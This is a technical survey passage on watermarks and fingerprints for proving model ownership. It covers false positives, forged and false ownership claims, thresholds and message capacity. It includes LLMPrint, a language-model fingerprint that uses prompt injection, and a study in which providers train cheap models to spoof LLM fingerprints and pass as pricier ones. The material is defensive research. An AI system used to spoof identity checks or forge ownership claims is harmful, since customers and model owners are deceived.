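*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind called LLMPrint. The owner picks a pair of words and searches for a prompt that makes the source model slightly more likely to begin its answer with one than with the other. The preference has to be slight so that another model could easily have the opposite one. About 300 such prompts, at one bit each, give a string to compare with the suspect model's. The threshold is the average match rate of some unrelated models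 plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

Hu and colleagues tested five base models and about 700 public models derived from them. With access to text answers only, LLMPrint detected 87% to 96% of the models that somebody had trained further and 81% to 98% of the quantised ones. False positive rates ranged from zero to 1.5%. The table compares it with two earlier fingerprints, using Llama-3-8B as the source model:

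| Test | Further-trained copies detected | False positives | Quantised copies detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMPrint | 94.4% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| TRAP | 59.6% | 50.0% | 79.2% | 59.4% |
| LLMmap | 78.9% | 8.2% | 33.3% | 56.3% |

LLMmap, which compares styles of answering, flagged a larger share of unrelated models than of real copies when tested on quantised models. This may be partly due to the choice of threshold. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) fixed the false positive rate at 3% for every method. At that rate, TRAP detected between 51% and 74% of the copies of three source models. The paper's own test, TOPF, detected 54% for Llama-3.1-8B, 87% for Mistral-7B and all of them for Qwen2.5-7B.

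LLMPrint produced no false positives in hundreds of negative cases, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the cases were independent. For each base model, the unrelated models all derive from the other four bases, and models from the same base probably pass or fail together. If they always did, four families without a false positive would show only that the chance of a new family triggering one is at most 53%, at 95% confidence. One of the five bases is a DeepSeek model built on an older Qwen model, so it is a fairly demanding comparison for Qwen3-8B.

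A shared pretrained base would be a harder case still. If the owner's model began as Llama-3-8B, its fingerprint might well come from Llama and could then match many other companies' Llama derivatives. The same robustness that lets LLMPrint detect 94% of those derivatives for Llama's developer would then produce false positives for this owner. An embedded watermark with random replies avoids the problem because the other derivatives never received it.

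### A similarity score without a baseline

Tests that read a model's internal activity have the same problem. REEF, a fingerprinting method for language models, gives two models the same 200 questions and records each model's activity in a middle layer. For each model, it then tabulates how similar the activity is between every pair of questions. It scores how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1, and treats models that score below 0.5 as unrelated.

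Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, applied this measure to random numbers. Two unrelated sets scored 0.976. With $n$ questions and $d$ numbers per question, random data scores about

$$\frac{d}{d+n} = \frac{8192}{8192+200} = 0.976$$

The score is high because long random lists have almost nothing in common with one another, so the large entries in both tables are mainly those that compare a question with itself. A standard correction lowers the score to 0.001.

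Even after the correction, a cutoff of 0.5 would wrongly classify independently trained models as related. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models that do not derive from one another, including Llama, Mistral and Falcon models, and every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training on similar text for similar purposes therefore seems to explain much of the resemblance.

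In the researchers' reproduction of REEF, related models scored 0.80 on average and unrelated models 0.65, but the ranges overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 against Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers class as unrelated. A score of 0.68 therefore couldn't establish whether two models were related.

Calibration makes REEF far more useful. Yang, Liang and colleagues found that, with the false positive rate fixed at 3%, it detected about 90% of the models derived from Llama-3.1-8B and 89% of those derived from Mistral-7B, but only 49% of those derived from Qwen2.5-7B. Their own test checks whether the suspect model resembles the source model more than it resembles several public models. This corrects for the resemblance that all language models share, but would not correct for a resemblance between the source model and one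 honestly trained competitor with unusually similar training data.

### Another model's text in the training data

A model can also inherit a text watermark by accident, by training on web pages that contain the source model's answers. A positive test is then a false positive for extraction, even though the signal did come from the source model.

An owner cannot use a very small p-value to distinguish accidental inheritance from extraction. Suppose a key marks half of all words as favoured, and a model trained entirely on watermarked text picks favoured words 60% of the time. If the preference shrinks in proportion to the share of watermarked text, a model with 1% of such text would pick them 50.1% of the time. In four million words that is 4,000 extra favoured words, against a typical chance variation of 1,000. An uncontaminated model would produce such an excess about three times in 100,000,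 so the owner would have strong evidence that the model inherited the watermark, even though the developer could have picked up the watermarked text by accident.

The size of the preference is more informative. At 58%, accidental contamination would be hard to believe, since most of the training text would have to come from the source model. But a thief who mixed stolen answers with 99 times as much other text would also end up near 50.1%. The owner would need other evidence, such as account records, to tell this thief from an honest developer. Watermarks that appear only in response to secret prompts are much less likely to spread by accident.

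The contaminated model learned from the source model's text, but its developer did not copy the model, so whether it counts as independent depends on the accusation. An owner who wants to prove extraction should therefore include models with ordinary web contamination among the reference models and set the threshold above their scores. The owner cannot estimate those scores from models trained before the source model's release, because those models lack this contamination.

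### Choosing reference models that might fail

A useful set of reference models includes the honestly trained models most likely to trigger the test being used. For the ten-class classifier in the running example, the owner should train some networks on the same photographs from different random starting weights, and others on separately collected photographs of the same subjects. If the triggers are altered pictures, some networks need adversarial training. If the source model started from a public pretrained network, some reference models should start from that network too.

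Fingerprints that pass easier tests can do poorly against such a set. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines independent models as ones trained from scratch on the same or similar data, with different random starting points or designs. On CIFAR-100, a randomly chosen copy scored higher than a randomly chosen independent model 71% of the time with IPGuard, an established fingerprint based on inputs near the decision boundary, and 94% of the time with LiteGuard. Guessing would give 50%. LiteGuard needs fewer trained models because it also learns from snapshots taken during each training run. Snapshots add variety, but they come from the same run, so they cannot replace separately trained models when the owner estimates the false positive rate.

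The owner should also report the rate separately for each kind of reference model. If a test flags all three adversarially trained networks in a set of 30 and none of the others, its average false positive rate is 10%, but a developer who uses adversarial training can expect to be accused. Showing that the rate for each kind is below 5% therefore takes 59 models of that kind. Training 59 ImageNet networks would cost about $2,500 at the price Lukas and colleagues give. Nobody could afford to train 59 large language models, so their owners have a stronger reason to use randomly drawn replies.

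## False positives produced by a dishonest accuser

With 100 pictures and ten classes, a threshold of 28 matches limits the false positive rate to about one in a million if the owner draws the labels at random. A dishonest owner can instead choose triggers and labels that independently trained models will match, and then this limit does not hold.

*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad et al., 2026) tested random and chosen keys on spiking networks, whose neurons send a pulse when an internal charge reaches a limit. Each bit of the watermark depends on whether a particular neuron is above its limit at a particular moment while the network processes a secret input. The researchers tried 30,000 random 64-bit keys on 20 marked copies of a language model and one unmarked copy, and no key reached the threshold of 51 matching bits on any of them. On a smaller, unmarked network, an honest random key matched 13 of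 32 bits, but a key chosen after inspecting the network matched all 32, because the claimant could pick neurons that already gave the right bits.

### The dispute procedure

Liu and colleagues describe a common procedure for watermarks and fingerprints that use trigger sets. An accuser claims that a suspect's model derives from the accuser's own, and a judge decides:

1. The accuser trains a source model and creates a trigger set.
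2. The accuser makes a cryptographic commitment to their identity, the model, the pictures and the labels, and obtains a secure timestamp for it, for example by posting it on a public bulletin board.
3. The suspect puts a model online.
4. The accuser opens the commitment for the judge, who checks that it is valid and older than any commitment the suspect has made.
5. The judge runs the triggers on both models and accepts the claim if both score above the threshold.

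The judge needs only query access to the suspect's model. If both parties have valid claims, *DAWN* gives priority to the commitment published earlier. Riaño and colleagues also include a hash of the marked model's file in the commitment, which ties the key to one release.

Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp. An accuser can therefore fit a key to a model already online and commit to that key today, and an honest developer would have no earlier commitment to answer with. This gives developers a reason to register their models even if they never intend to accuse anyone, unless judges accept other evidence of a release date.

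### Forging a claim to an existing model

In forgery, someone claims to own an existing model. Boenisch lists three ways to do this: recovering the owner's watermark and presenting it as one's own, adding a second watermark, or finding a key that the model already happens to match.

A forger who has the model's weights can easily find a key for Uchida and colleagues' scheme, which reads each bit from the sign of a sum. The forger draws a random matrix, chooses any message, and reverses the signs of every row that gives the wrong bit. The resulting matrix is a key that extracts the chosen message perfectly from the unchanged model.

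Forging a trigger set takes slightly more work. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, forged one without the original training data in about 100 seconds, or 5% of the time needed to train the network. After they fine-tuned the network for other tasks, it recognised the forged triggers slightly better than the real ones. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) describes similar forgeries of dataset watermarks and concludes that the evidence is legally ambiguous unless the owner can prove whose mark came first.

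Timestamps settle most of these cases, because the owner can commit to the watermark before releasing the model, while a forger needs the finished model first. For owners without a timestamp, Lee and colleagues suggest that the judge ask both parties for an equally accurate model without a watermark. The owner can supply one, but a thief who has only the watermarked copy can't. This safeguard fails if the thief can remove the watermark, which is often possible with little loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues reply that a thief who could remove the watermark would have deployed the clean copy and avoided the dispute.

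Fan and colleagues proposed a different remedy, a secret "passport" that sets some of the network's internal scaling factors. The network is supposed to be accurate only with the right passport, so low accuracy should reveal a forgery. Liu and colleagues cite later work that found substitute passports with high accuracy. *CHIP* (2025) adds a hash check to passports. In its tests, forged passports reduced accuracy by an average of 13.68%, which exposed only some of the false claims, so the scheme also relies on the hash to reject forgeries.

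### Claims prepared before the model exists

Before the suspect's model exists, the accuser commits to triggers that many future models will match. Liu and colleagues call this a false claim. The commitment's timestamp is genuine, so checking it does not help the suspect.

Adi and colleagues had anticipated this danger. They required "non-trivial ownership", meaning that even someone who knows the watermarking algorithm cannot prepare a key in advance and use it to claim models they have never seen. Their formal analysis assumes that networks label meaningless pictures at random. An accuser can get around this requirement by using pictures that most networks label in a predictable way.

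A dishonest accuser needs no skill to produce a false positive under schemes such as Frontier Stitching, which teach the watermarked model correct answers. The accuser can commit to ordinary photographs with correct labels, and every competent classifier will match them. Most other schemes count a match only if the suspect model gives the committed label and that label is wrong. Under these schemes, the accuser can use transferable adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so that many separately trained networks make the same mistake.

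A stolen copy gives the committed wrong answer because the owner trained the source model to give it. An independently trained model gives the same kind of answer to a transferable adversarial example without having been trained to, and a judge who sees only the answers cannot tell the two cases apart. Liu and colleagues conclude that preventing false claims is as hard as preventing transferable adversarial examples, which is an open problem. Their argument depends on the accuser choosing the triggers freely and on the judge using a threshold set for honestly chosen triggers.

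The researchers tested six schemes. For CIFAR-10 and for ten ImageNet classes, the accuser and the suspect trained networks of different designs on separate halves of the data. The third suspect was Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that detects facial features. The accuser knew nothing about its design or training data and used a network trained on CelebA, a public collection of faces. Each trigger set contained 100 altered pictures whose original content was still clearly recognisable.

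The table compares the suspect's score with the highest of the judge's three possible thresholds, all in per cent:

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 score | Threshold | ImageNet score | Threshold | Rekognition score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 94.3 | 48.0 | 72.6 | 32.0 | 68.4 | 59.0 |
| EWE | 69.3 | 64.0 | 87.6 | 63.0 | 68.0 | 3.7 |
| Li (b) | 94.3 | 100.0 | 72.6 | 100.0 | 68.4 | 56.0 |
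| DAWN | 69.3 | 76.0 | 87.6 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 45.0 |
| Conferrable examples | 94.3 | 87.0 | 72.6 | 46.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 |
| Dataset inference | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 76.5 | 99.9 | 20.0 |

Li (b) is a watermark whose triggers look almost identical to ordinary photographs. Conferrable examples are a fingerprint made of altered images that should fool the source model and its surrogates but not reference models. The figures for dataset inference are scaled differences between private and public examples rather than match rates.

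Every false claim passed the midway threshold. Li (b) was the only scheme that resisted at the strictest threshold on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but only because that threshold was 100%. The judge's rule requires a score above the threshold, so even an exact copy of the source model would not have been flagged. The false claim succeeded on Rekognition, where the threshold was 56%. DAWN also resisted in the CIFAR-10 test shown here, but it failed when the two networks had the same design or the same training data.

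The results in the six rows are not independent. Three schemes have identical scores because the same kind of altered picture works against all of them, and another kind works against both EWE and DAWN. The scores for Adi, EWE and DAWN therefore differ less than their thresholds do.

The Rekognition result also depends on how strict the judge is. The face classifier had only two answers, so by the chance formula, limiting false positives to one in a million would require 74 matches, and a score of 68.4% would fail. But the judge's lowest-scoring surrogate matched only 59%, so this threshold would also miss some stolen copies.

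Creating the triggers took 9 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting network training, and an accuser can reuse them against any number of future models. The accuser's own model can be mediocre. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model had 75.0% accuracy beat every midway threshold against a suspect model with 86.3% accuracy. But the accuser does need data similar to the suspect's, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether false claims work against models trained on rare or private data. *SWAP* (2025) extends the definition of a false claim to soft prompts, which are learned inputs that adapt an image-and-text model to a particular task.

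### Triggers checked or supplied by the judge

These attacks exploit thresholds that the judge calibrated on honestly made triggers. The judge can instead test the accuser's triggers on newly trained reference models. Liu and colleagues suggest rejecting the claim if the test flags all of these models as stolen.

A stricter rule would require the suspect model to match more triggers than any of the judge's $r$ reference models. A false claim against an honest model from the same population would then succeed with probability at most $1/(r+1)$, however the accuser chose the triggers.

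The accuser must not know the judge's models when choosing the triggers, because they could then design triggers that fail on those models. Repeated disputes could reveal how the judge's models behave, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of disputes or making them expensive. An accuser who registers ten trigger sets and presents only the most successful one raises the limit on the false-positive probability tenfold. Timestamps remain necessary, because an accuser who has already seen the suspect's model can tailor triggers to it alone.

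This check hardly affects the false negative rate when the trigger labels are random, because honest models match few of them and the threshold stays low. It raises the rate more when honest models often match the labels anyway, as with Pautov and colleagues' blended photographs. A threshold above the highest-scoring reference model would then miss some real surrogates.

Alternatively, the judge can generate the triggers. If the judge draws the labels at random and gives them to the owner before training, the chance formula applies again, and the owner can use the same threshold. This protects suspects without adding false negatives. However, the judge would have to serve every owner who wants a watermark, although few would ever start a dispute, and would hold the secrets needed to remove all those watermarks. For fingerprints, the judge can wait until a dispute arises to generate them.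 The method does not work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries, or for dataset inference, where the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand.

For DAWN, customers could sign their queries so that the accuser cannot alter them later, but an accuser could still collude with a customer. Liu and colleagues consider punishing customers who sign altered queries, but acknowledge that this may be unrealistic.

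A judge could also require the accuser to prove that the watermark or fingerprint was generated correctly. Verifiable computation makes this possible without the judge rerunning the program. For a watermark, though, the program starts from pictures the accuser has chosen, so the accuser can supply adversarial examples and then prove every later step correct. For a fingerprint computed from the source model, a proof could work if it also covered the model's training, since the accuser could otherwise rig the model. Liu and colleagues call the overhead of such a proof overwhelming. Requiring a proof leaves the match threshold unchanged, so it doesn't directly cause false negatives.

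The suspect can also harden the model through adversarial training. In a CIFAR-10 test, this reduced the share of false triggers matched from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the midway threshold of 29% for Adi and colleagues' scheme. An innocent suspect must accept lower accuracy, which fell from 86.3% to 83.1% in the test, and training that takes 3 to 30 times as long as usual. Hardening can also increase the risk of a false positive, because Frontier Stitching is more likely to flag hardened models.

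### Answers derived from a hash

A cryptographic hash can replace the judge's random draw, because even the smallest change to its input produces an unrelated output. If the hash of the complete set of pictures determines the labels, the accuser can no longer choose labels that suit the pictures.

Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, apply this idea to watermarks in the weights. Their scheme, NeuralMark, modifies that of Uchida and colleagues:

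1. The owner draws a random key matrix and hashes it to obtain a message of 256 bits.
2. The owner writes the message repeatedly alongside the list of weights and keeps only the weights next to a 1. After four rounds of this, about one-sixteenth remain.
3. The owner averages the remaining weights into a shorter list and trains the network so that the key reads the message from it.
4. The judge recomputes the hash and accepts the claim if the message is correct and at least 88.28% of its bits match.

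Under NeuralMark, reversing one row of the key changes the whole message, so a forger can no longer fit the rows one by one. In Yao and colleagues' tests, forged keys matched every bit under Uchida and colleagues' scheme but only about 49% of bits under NeuralMark. The NeuralMark test used ten random forgeries, so it confirms the expected chance rate but gives little information about how the scheme would handle a more inventive forger.

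Selecting weights this way also helps the watermark survive when a thief embeds another one, because the two watermarks mostly use different weights. In one test, the thief gave the new watermark 1,000 times the usual emphasis in training. NeuralMark kept every bit of the original watermark, while Uchida and colleagues' scheme kept 53.9%.

The threshold has to be very strict because the accuser can try many keys. At 88.28%, or 226 of 256 bits, a random key matches with probability about $2^{-126}$. (Yao and colleagues give a limit of $2^{-128}$, which would take 227 bits.) An accuser who tried a trillion keys would still almost certainly fail. But such a strict threshold also raises the risk of false negatives. A copy that kept three-quarters of the bits would go undetected, although an unrelated model would match that many with probability below $10^{-15}$. NeuralMark kept all its bits in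 the fine-tuning tests, but like Uchida and colleagues' scheme, it requires the suspect model's weights and would not survive extraction.

The trade-off is sharper for trigger sets. Suppose a hash assigns the labels for 100 pictures in ten classes, and 28 matching labels count as proof of ownership. About one set in three million would match a given list of answers that well by chance. An accuser who can predict how most networks will answer could search through that many sets on an ordinary computer. Lowering the probability of a chance match to $2^{-128}$ would require a threshold of 65. After fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues' models for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 returned 51% and 60% of the labels from Adi and colleagues' scheme, so the higher threshold would miss both models, which the lower one would detect.

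The same problem affects Chain & Hash, the language-model watermark introduced in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024). Its chance false positive rate is at most 0.07%, which may be low enough if the owner is honest, but an accuser who could predict other models' replies would need only about 1,500 attempts to find a suitable set. Requiring all ten replies to match, instead of two, would reduce the probability to $2^{-80}$, but a stolen copy that failed to reproduce even one reply would go undetected.

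As Riaño and colleagues acknowledge, hashing does not stop an accuser from registering many keys and waiting for one to match. Their test of 30,000 random keys puts an upper limit of 0.01% per key on the false positive rate, so on that evidence alone, one of 10,000 registered keys might match at least one of the 21 models tested. A judge could allow for this by dividing the acceptable false positive rate by the number of keys an accuser has registered, provided that accusers can't register keys under other names.

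### Targeted fingerprints

Fingerprints that measure how similar two models are can also produce false claims. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) altered pictures to make them so easy to classify that different models all gave the correct answer with high confidence. With an existing fingerprint, ModelDiff, this reduced the average distance between independent models and a source model that classifies dog breeds from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies were 0.108 away on average, so the independent models appeared more similar to the source than the copies did. With another fingerprint, Zest, the copies were still closer on average, at 0.095 compared with 0.114 for independent models.

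FIT-Print instead requires the model's responses to match a target registered in advance, such as a logo of 16 × 16 black and white squares. The owner alters test pictures until the source model and some surrogate models produce the logo. The judge accepts a claim if at most 31.6% of the 256 bits are wrong. If each bit were a coin flip, the probability of this would be below one in a billion.

That calculation again assumes nobody chose the pictures to incriminate other models, so Shao and colleagues tested an accuser who included independent models when creating the pictures. The error rates on other independent models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold. This is encouraging, but the accuser followed FIT-Print's own procedure, and Shao and colleagues say they have no formal proof of resistance.

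The definition allows a simpler false claim. In one version of FIT-Print, a bit is 1 if altering a picture barely changes the model's output. If the judge accepted unaltered pictures and a target of all ones, every model would match the target perfectly. The judge would have to assign the target, or at least exclude trivial targets, and check that the alterations are reasonable. The scheme also relies on a trusted registry, which does not exist yet.

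With access to the models' full outputs, FIT-Print identified all 48 copies and flagged none of the independent models in 144 comparisons. The margin is narrower when the suspect model returns only its top label. In the ModelDiff-based version, copies then had an average error rate of 22.7% and independent models 36.9%, with the threshold at 31.6%. A judge who lowered the threshold to guard against false claims would soon start missing copies. With labels alone, FIT-Print also cannot check copies that a thief has adapted to a different task.

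### Providers who want a positive result

A suspect can also benefit from a false positive. Customers sometimes use fingerprints to check that a service is running the expensive language model it advertises. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) describes fingerprint spoofing, in which a provider trains a cheaper model to pass this check. In one test, the fingerprint LLMmap identified a model with 2 billion parameters as a related model with 7 billion in 95% of cases, up from 12% before the training. The larger model itself passed 92% of the time. The smaller model still scored only 38% on a general knowledge exam, compared with 59% for the larger one.

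## What the two requirements cost in accuracy and message length

An owner can reduce false negatives by embedding a watermark more firmly, and false positives by making its message longer. Both changes place more demands on weights that also have to perform the ordinary task. In their 2021 survey, Li and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between capacity, fidelity and robustness, in which a longer message leaves less room for the other two. For example, an owner can protect a bit by spreading it over many weights or adding redundant bits, but this leaves less room for the message.

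### How many bits fit into a layer

Uchida and colleagues' scheme asks very little of the weights for each bit, since one weighted sum only has to have the right sign. If the key is random, $n$ weights can satisfy almost any message of up to about $2n$ bits and almost none that is longer. The survey's measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with this general limit:

| Weights available | Limit of about $2n$ bits | Longest message read without errors | Test error with that message | Next length tested |
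|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1,152 | 1,024 | 8.43% | 2,048 (28% of bits wrong) |
| 1,152 | 2,304 | 2,048 | 8.93% | 4,096 (26% of bits wrong) |
| 2,304 | 4,608 | 4,096 | 8.60% | – |

The unmarked network misclassified 8.04% of test images, so the longest messages added between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points. Some of that may be chance, because a test on 10,000 photographs measures an error rate of 8% only to within about 0.3 points. A network with a 2,048-bit message in the largest layer misclassified 7.75%, slightly less than the unmarked one.

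Message length also affects robustness. With a short message, training can push every sum well away from zero. With a message near the maximum length, few settings of the weights encode all of it, and those settings leave some sums so close to zero that a small change reverses the bit. The 4,096-bit message still survived 20 rounds of fine-tuning without an error, but this was a weak test because the fine-tuning used the original training data.

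A related scheme, spread-transform dither modulation (ST-DM), slightly exceeds the limit by dividing the number line into narrow bands that stand alternately for 0 and 1, so a sum can give the right bit in many places along the line. In the survey, ST-DM put 1,200 bits into the layer with 576 weights, and the network's test error was 7.96%. But the bands were only about 0.31 wide, so shifting a sum by 0.16 is enough to reverse any bit. Under Uchida and colleagues' scheme, the owner can move a sum as far from zero as the task allows. The survey found the two schemes similarly robust to fine-tuning, but a thief deliberately attacking the watermark can exploit ST-DM's narrow bands.

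### Accuracy lost to embedding

Lukas and colleagues measured the embedding loss of the eleven schemes they tested, which is the unmarked model's test accuracy minus the marked model's. The loss was about one percentage point on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, except for DeepSigns, which lost more than three points on ImageNet. DeepMarks had the lowest loss on both data sets. For a classifier that is right about 95% of the time, losing one point means making about a fifth more mistakes.

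On CIFAR-10, removing a watermark also lowered accuracy by less than one point. An owner may therefore give up as much accuracy to embed a watermark as a thief gives up to erase it. Computing time is less of a concern, since embedding took at most about 20% of the original training time on CIFAR-10 and under 2% on ImageNet.

Average accuracy can hide severe damage to one part of the task. Lukas and colleagues found that with two of the schemes, Content and Jia, a network might forget an entire class while learning the watermark. On ImageNet, this lowers average accuracy by only about 0.1 points, so they recommend measuring accuracy for each class. In the running example, which has ten classes, the same failure would lower the average by about nine points and be easy to notice.

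### Watermarks that last because they do damage

A watermark can be more robust if the network stops recognising one of its classes. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Reliable Model Watermarking* with a deliberately crude watermark for CIFAR-100. They took ordinary photographs of one class, labelled them as another, and trained the network on them after every normal batch. Surrogates trained on the network's answers reproduced this watermark better than those of any established scheme. In the extreme case, the network assigned every picture of the first class to the second, but its average accuracy fell by only about one percentage point because each class makes up 1% of the test.

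The watermark transfers easily because the network also mislabels ordinary photographs that resemble the triggers. A thief who submits such photographs gets wrong labels back and trains the surrogate model on them. When Zhu and colleagues trained on the relabelled photographs less often, accuracy on the damaged class recovered, but surrogates soon stopped inheriting the watermark.

They found the same mechanism in two published schemes. MBW trains the network to give wrong labels to trigger pictures, even when the pictures change slightly. MEA-Defender builds each trigger from pictures of two classes. On CIFAR-10, the networks marked with MBW and MEA-Defender got only 88.5% and 95.3% of their own training photographs right, whereas a normally trained network of the same design classifies nearly all of them correctly. The thief in these tests used the training photographs as queries. When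 the researchers left out the photographs that the source model misclassified, the share of the watermark that survived in the surrogate fell from 79% to 53% for MBW and from 88% to 30% for MEA-Defender. Much of the apparent robustness to extraction therefore came from ordinary mistakes that the source model passed on.

### Networks that are easier to fool

A trigger set can also make a network easier to fool with adversarial examples. If the owner's triggers are images of a "1" with a small square added and the label "9", the network learns to let a few pixels outweigh the rest of the image. An attacker can search for a pattern that has this effect without knowing the owner's square, because similar patterns often work too.

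Zhu and colleagues tested this on ten ImageNet classes with two attacks. One used the same pattern of at most 200 pixels, less than 0.5% of the image, on every photograph. The other used up to 50 pixels, chosen separately for each photograph.

| Watermark | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Single pattern succeeded | Separate patterns succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 2.4% | 32.4% |
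| Jia and colleagues | 95.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 97.2% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| MBW | 89.8% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.9% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' own | 98.0% | 2.5% | 21.2% |

Bansal and colleagues' certified watermark lowered ordinary accuracy by only about one point, but it raised the success rate of the single pattern from 2% to 71%. For a network that reads traffic signs or screens uploaded pictures, that increase could matter far more than the lost accuracy. An attacker without the weights can search for patterns on a surrogate. Patterns found on a surrogate of the MEA-Defender network fooled the original 48% of the time, compared with 16% for patterns found on an unmarked network, so a surrogate that inherits the watermark also helps the attacker find the original's weakness.

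Zhu and colleagues argue that every watermark based on wrong answers has this side effect, even if the owner assigns the labels at random. The evidence for random labels is weaker because the increase for MBW was much smaller than for the other three, partly because MBW's training makes the network more resistant. When an MBW network and an unmarked one both received adversarial training, the unmarked one was still harder to fool. The comparison did not include Adi and colleagues' scheme, whose 100 abstract images look nothing like ordinary photographs.

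As a remedy, the team trains the source model to correctly classify pictures that ordinary classifiers get wrong. They make these pictures with an image generator, and each is realistic and has an obvious subject. They also train the model to give less extreme probabilities and to answer consistently when part of a picture is missing, which makes its behaviour easier for a surrogate to copy. After extraction, the watermark score was 88% on CIFAR-10, 83% on CIFAR-100 and 68% on the ten ImageNet classes. Later watermarks may avoid the damage in other ways. For example, the one Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2025 adds a separate class of unrelated pictures instead of attaching wrong labels to altered ones.

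A watermark that relies on correct answers has the same integrity problem as Frontier Stitching, because a good independent classifier may also label the pictures correctly. Zhu and colleagues try to correct for this with a control set of generated pictures that the marked network still misclassifies. The watermark score is the accuracy on the triggers minus the accuracy on the controls, so a network doesn't score higher just because it is better at difficult pictures. Unmarked networks scored between −1% and 0.2%.

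A dishonest accuser could still pick triggers that most networks classify correctly and controls that most get wrong, so a judge would again have to supply the pictures and divide them at random. A thief can also weaken the remedy with adversarial fine-tuning, which lowered the score on CIFAR-10 to 56% and reduced accuracy by about five points.

### Searching a million keys

Message length affects how many copies an owner can tell apart. Suppose an owner sells a model to a million customers and embeds a different random 100-bit message, with its own key, in each copy. To check a suspect model against one customer, the owner needs 74 matching bits for a false positive rate below one in a million. But if the owner doesn't know which customer to suspect, they have to try all million keys. With the same threshold of 74, an unrelated model would match at least one customer's message about 56%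 of the time.

To keep the total risk below one in a million, each key's false positive rate must be at most one in a trillion. That requires 85 matching bits, since 84 would give a rate of about 1.3 in a trillion. The owner can then tolerate 15 bit errors, down from 26.

The higher threshold makes missed copies much more common. If a thief's modifications flip each bit with probability 20%, the copy matches 80 of the 100 bits on average. A threshold of 74 catches it 94% of the time, but a threshold of 85 catches it only 13% of the time. To search a million keys and still tolerate errors in 26% of the bits, the owner needs a message of about 210 bits. The extra bits take up room in the weights, which lowers the model's accuracy or leaves the watermark less firmly embedded.

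### Spending bits on error correction

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits so that a decoder can recover the message when some bits are wrong. In the simplest code, the owner embeds each bit three times and takes a majority vote. One hundred positions then carry 33 bits, and the decoder can correct one error in each group of three. More efficient codes spread the redundancy over the whole message. BCH codes, a standard family, offer these choices for 127 positions:

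| Message bits | Redundant bits | Errors the decoder can always correct |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 10 |
| 36 | 91 | 15 |
| 22 | 105 | 23 |
| 8 | 119 | 31 |

Distinguishing a million customers takes 20 message bits, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million. The owner could use the 22-bit version, which corrects errors in up to 18% of the positions. An unrelated model's bits would have about a 0.4 in a million chance of being decoded as a valid message. With a 64-bit serial number, the owner could tolerate only ten errors.

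The code is subject to the same trade-off. If the owner used 127 random bits for each customer and compared them all, the same limit on false positives would allow 24 errors, almost the same number as with the code. The code's practical advantage is that the owner can read the bits with one key and decode the customer's number directly.

### The attacker as noise on a channel

The length of a message is a poor guide to how much of it will survive an attack, and earlier definitions of capacity often ignored this. *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Li and Wang, 2022) defines capacity as the number of keys a model can hold before its performance falls below a set limit. If a classifier can learn at most 10,000 triggers and each key uses 100, its capacity is at most 100 keys. This definition accounts for the loss of fidelity but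 not for attacks.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*, define capacity by analogy with a noisy communication channel. The owner sends a message $m$ of $L$ bits through the model, and the judge receives $\hat m$. The noise is a thief who may change the weights in any way that lowers accuracy by at most $\delta$. The capacity is

$$C(\delta, L) = \min_{\theta}\; \max_{p(m)}\; I(m;\hat m)$$

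where $\theta$ is the thief's change to the weights, $p(m)$ is the probability with which the owner chooses each message, and $I(m;\hat m)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the received message reveals about the one sent. The thief picks the most damaging change that they can afford, so capacity falls as $\delta$ rises.

Let $\varepsilon_\delta$ be the largest share of bits that such a thief can make wrong, up to one half. Then

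$$C(\delta,L) \le L\,\big(1-H(\varepsilon_\delta)\big), \qquad H(x) = -x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

A string of 1,000 bits can carry at most 531 bits of information if 10% of its bits are wrong, 173 if 26% are wrong, and none if half are wrong. Searching a million keys takes about 40 bits of information, 20 to pick out one key and another 20 to keep the false positive rate below one in a million. When 26% of the bits are wrong, each position carries at most 0.173 bits, so the search needs about 230 positions, close to the 210 from the exact calculation.

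The owner also has to decide which copies are worth recognising. Suppose the identity to embed has $J$ bits, and the owner wants to recognise every copy whose accuracy is within $\Delta$ of the unmarked model's. The message must be long enough that

$$F(L) + \delta_J(L) \ge \Delta$$

where $F(L)$ is the accuracy lost to embedding and $\delta_J(L)$ is the further loss at which the thief reduces the capacity to $J$ bits. If $\Delta$ is 3 points and embedding costs 0.4, for example, escaping detection has to cost the thief at least 2.6. A longer message raises both terms, but the owner pays the first one. In principle, an owner could satisfy the condition by making the model three points worse, so the team counts such lengths as unacceptable.

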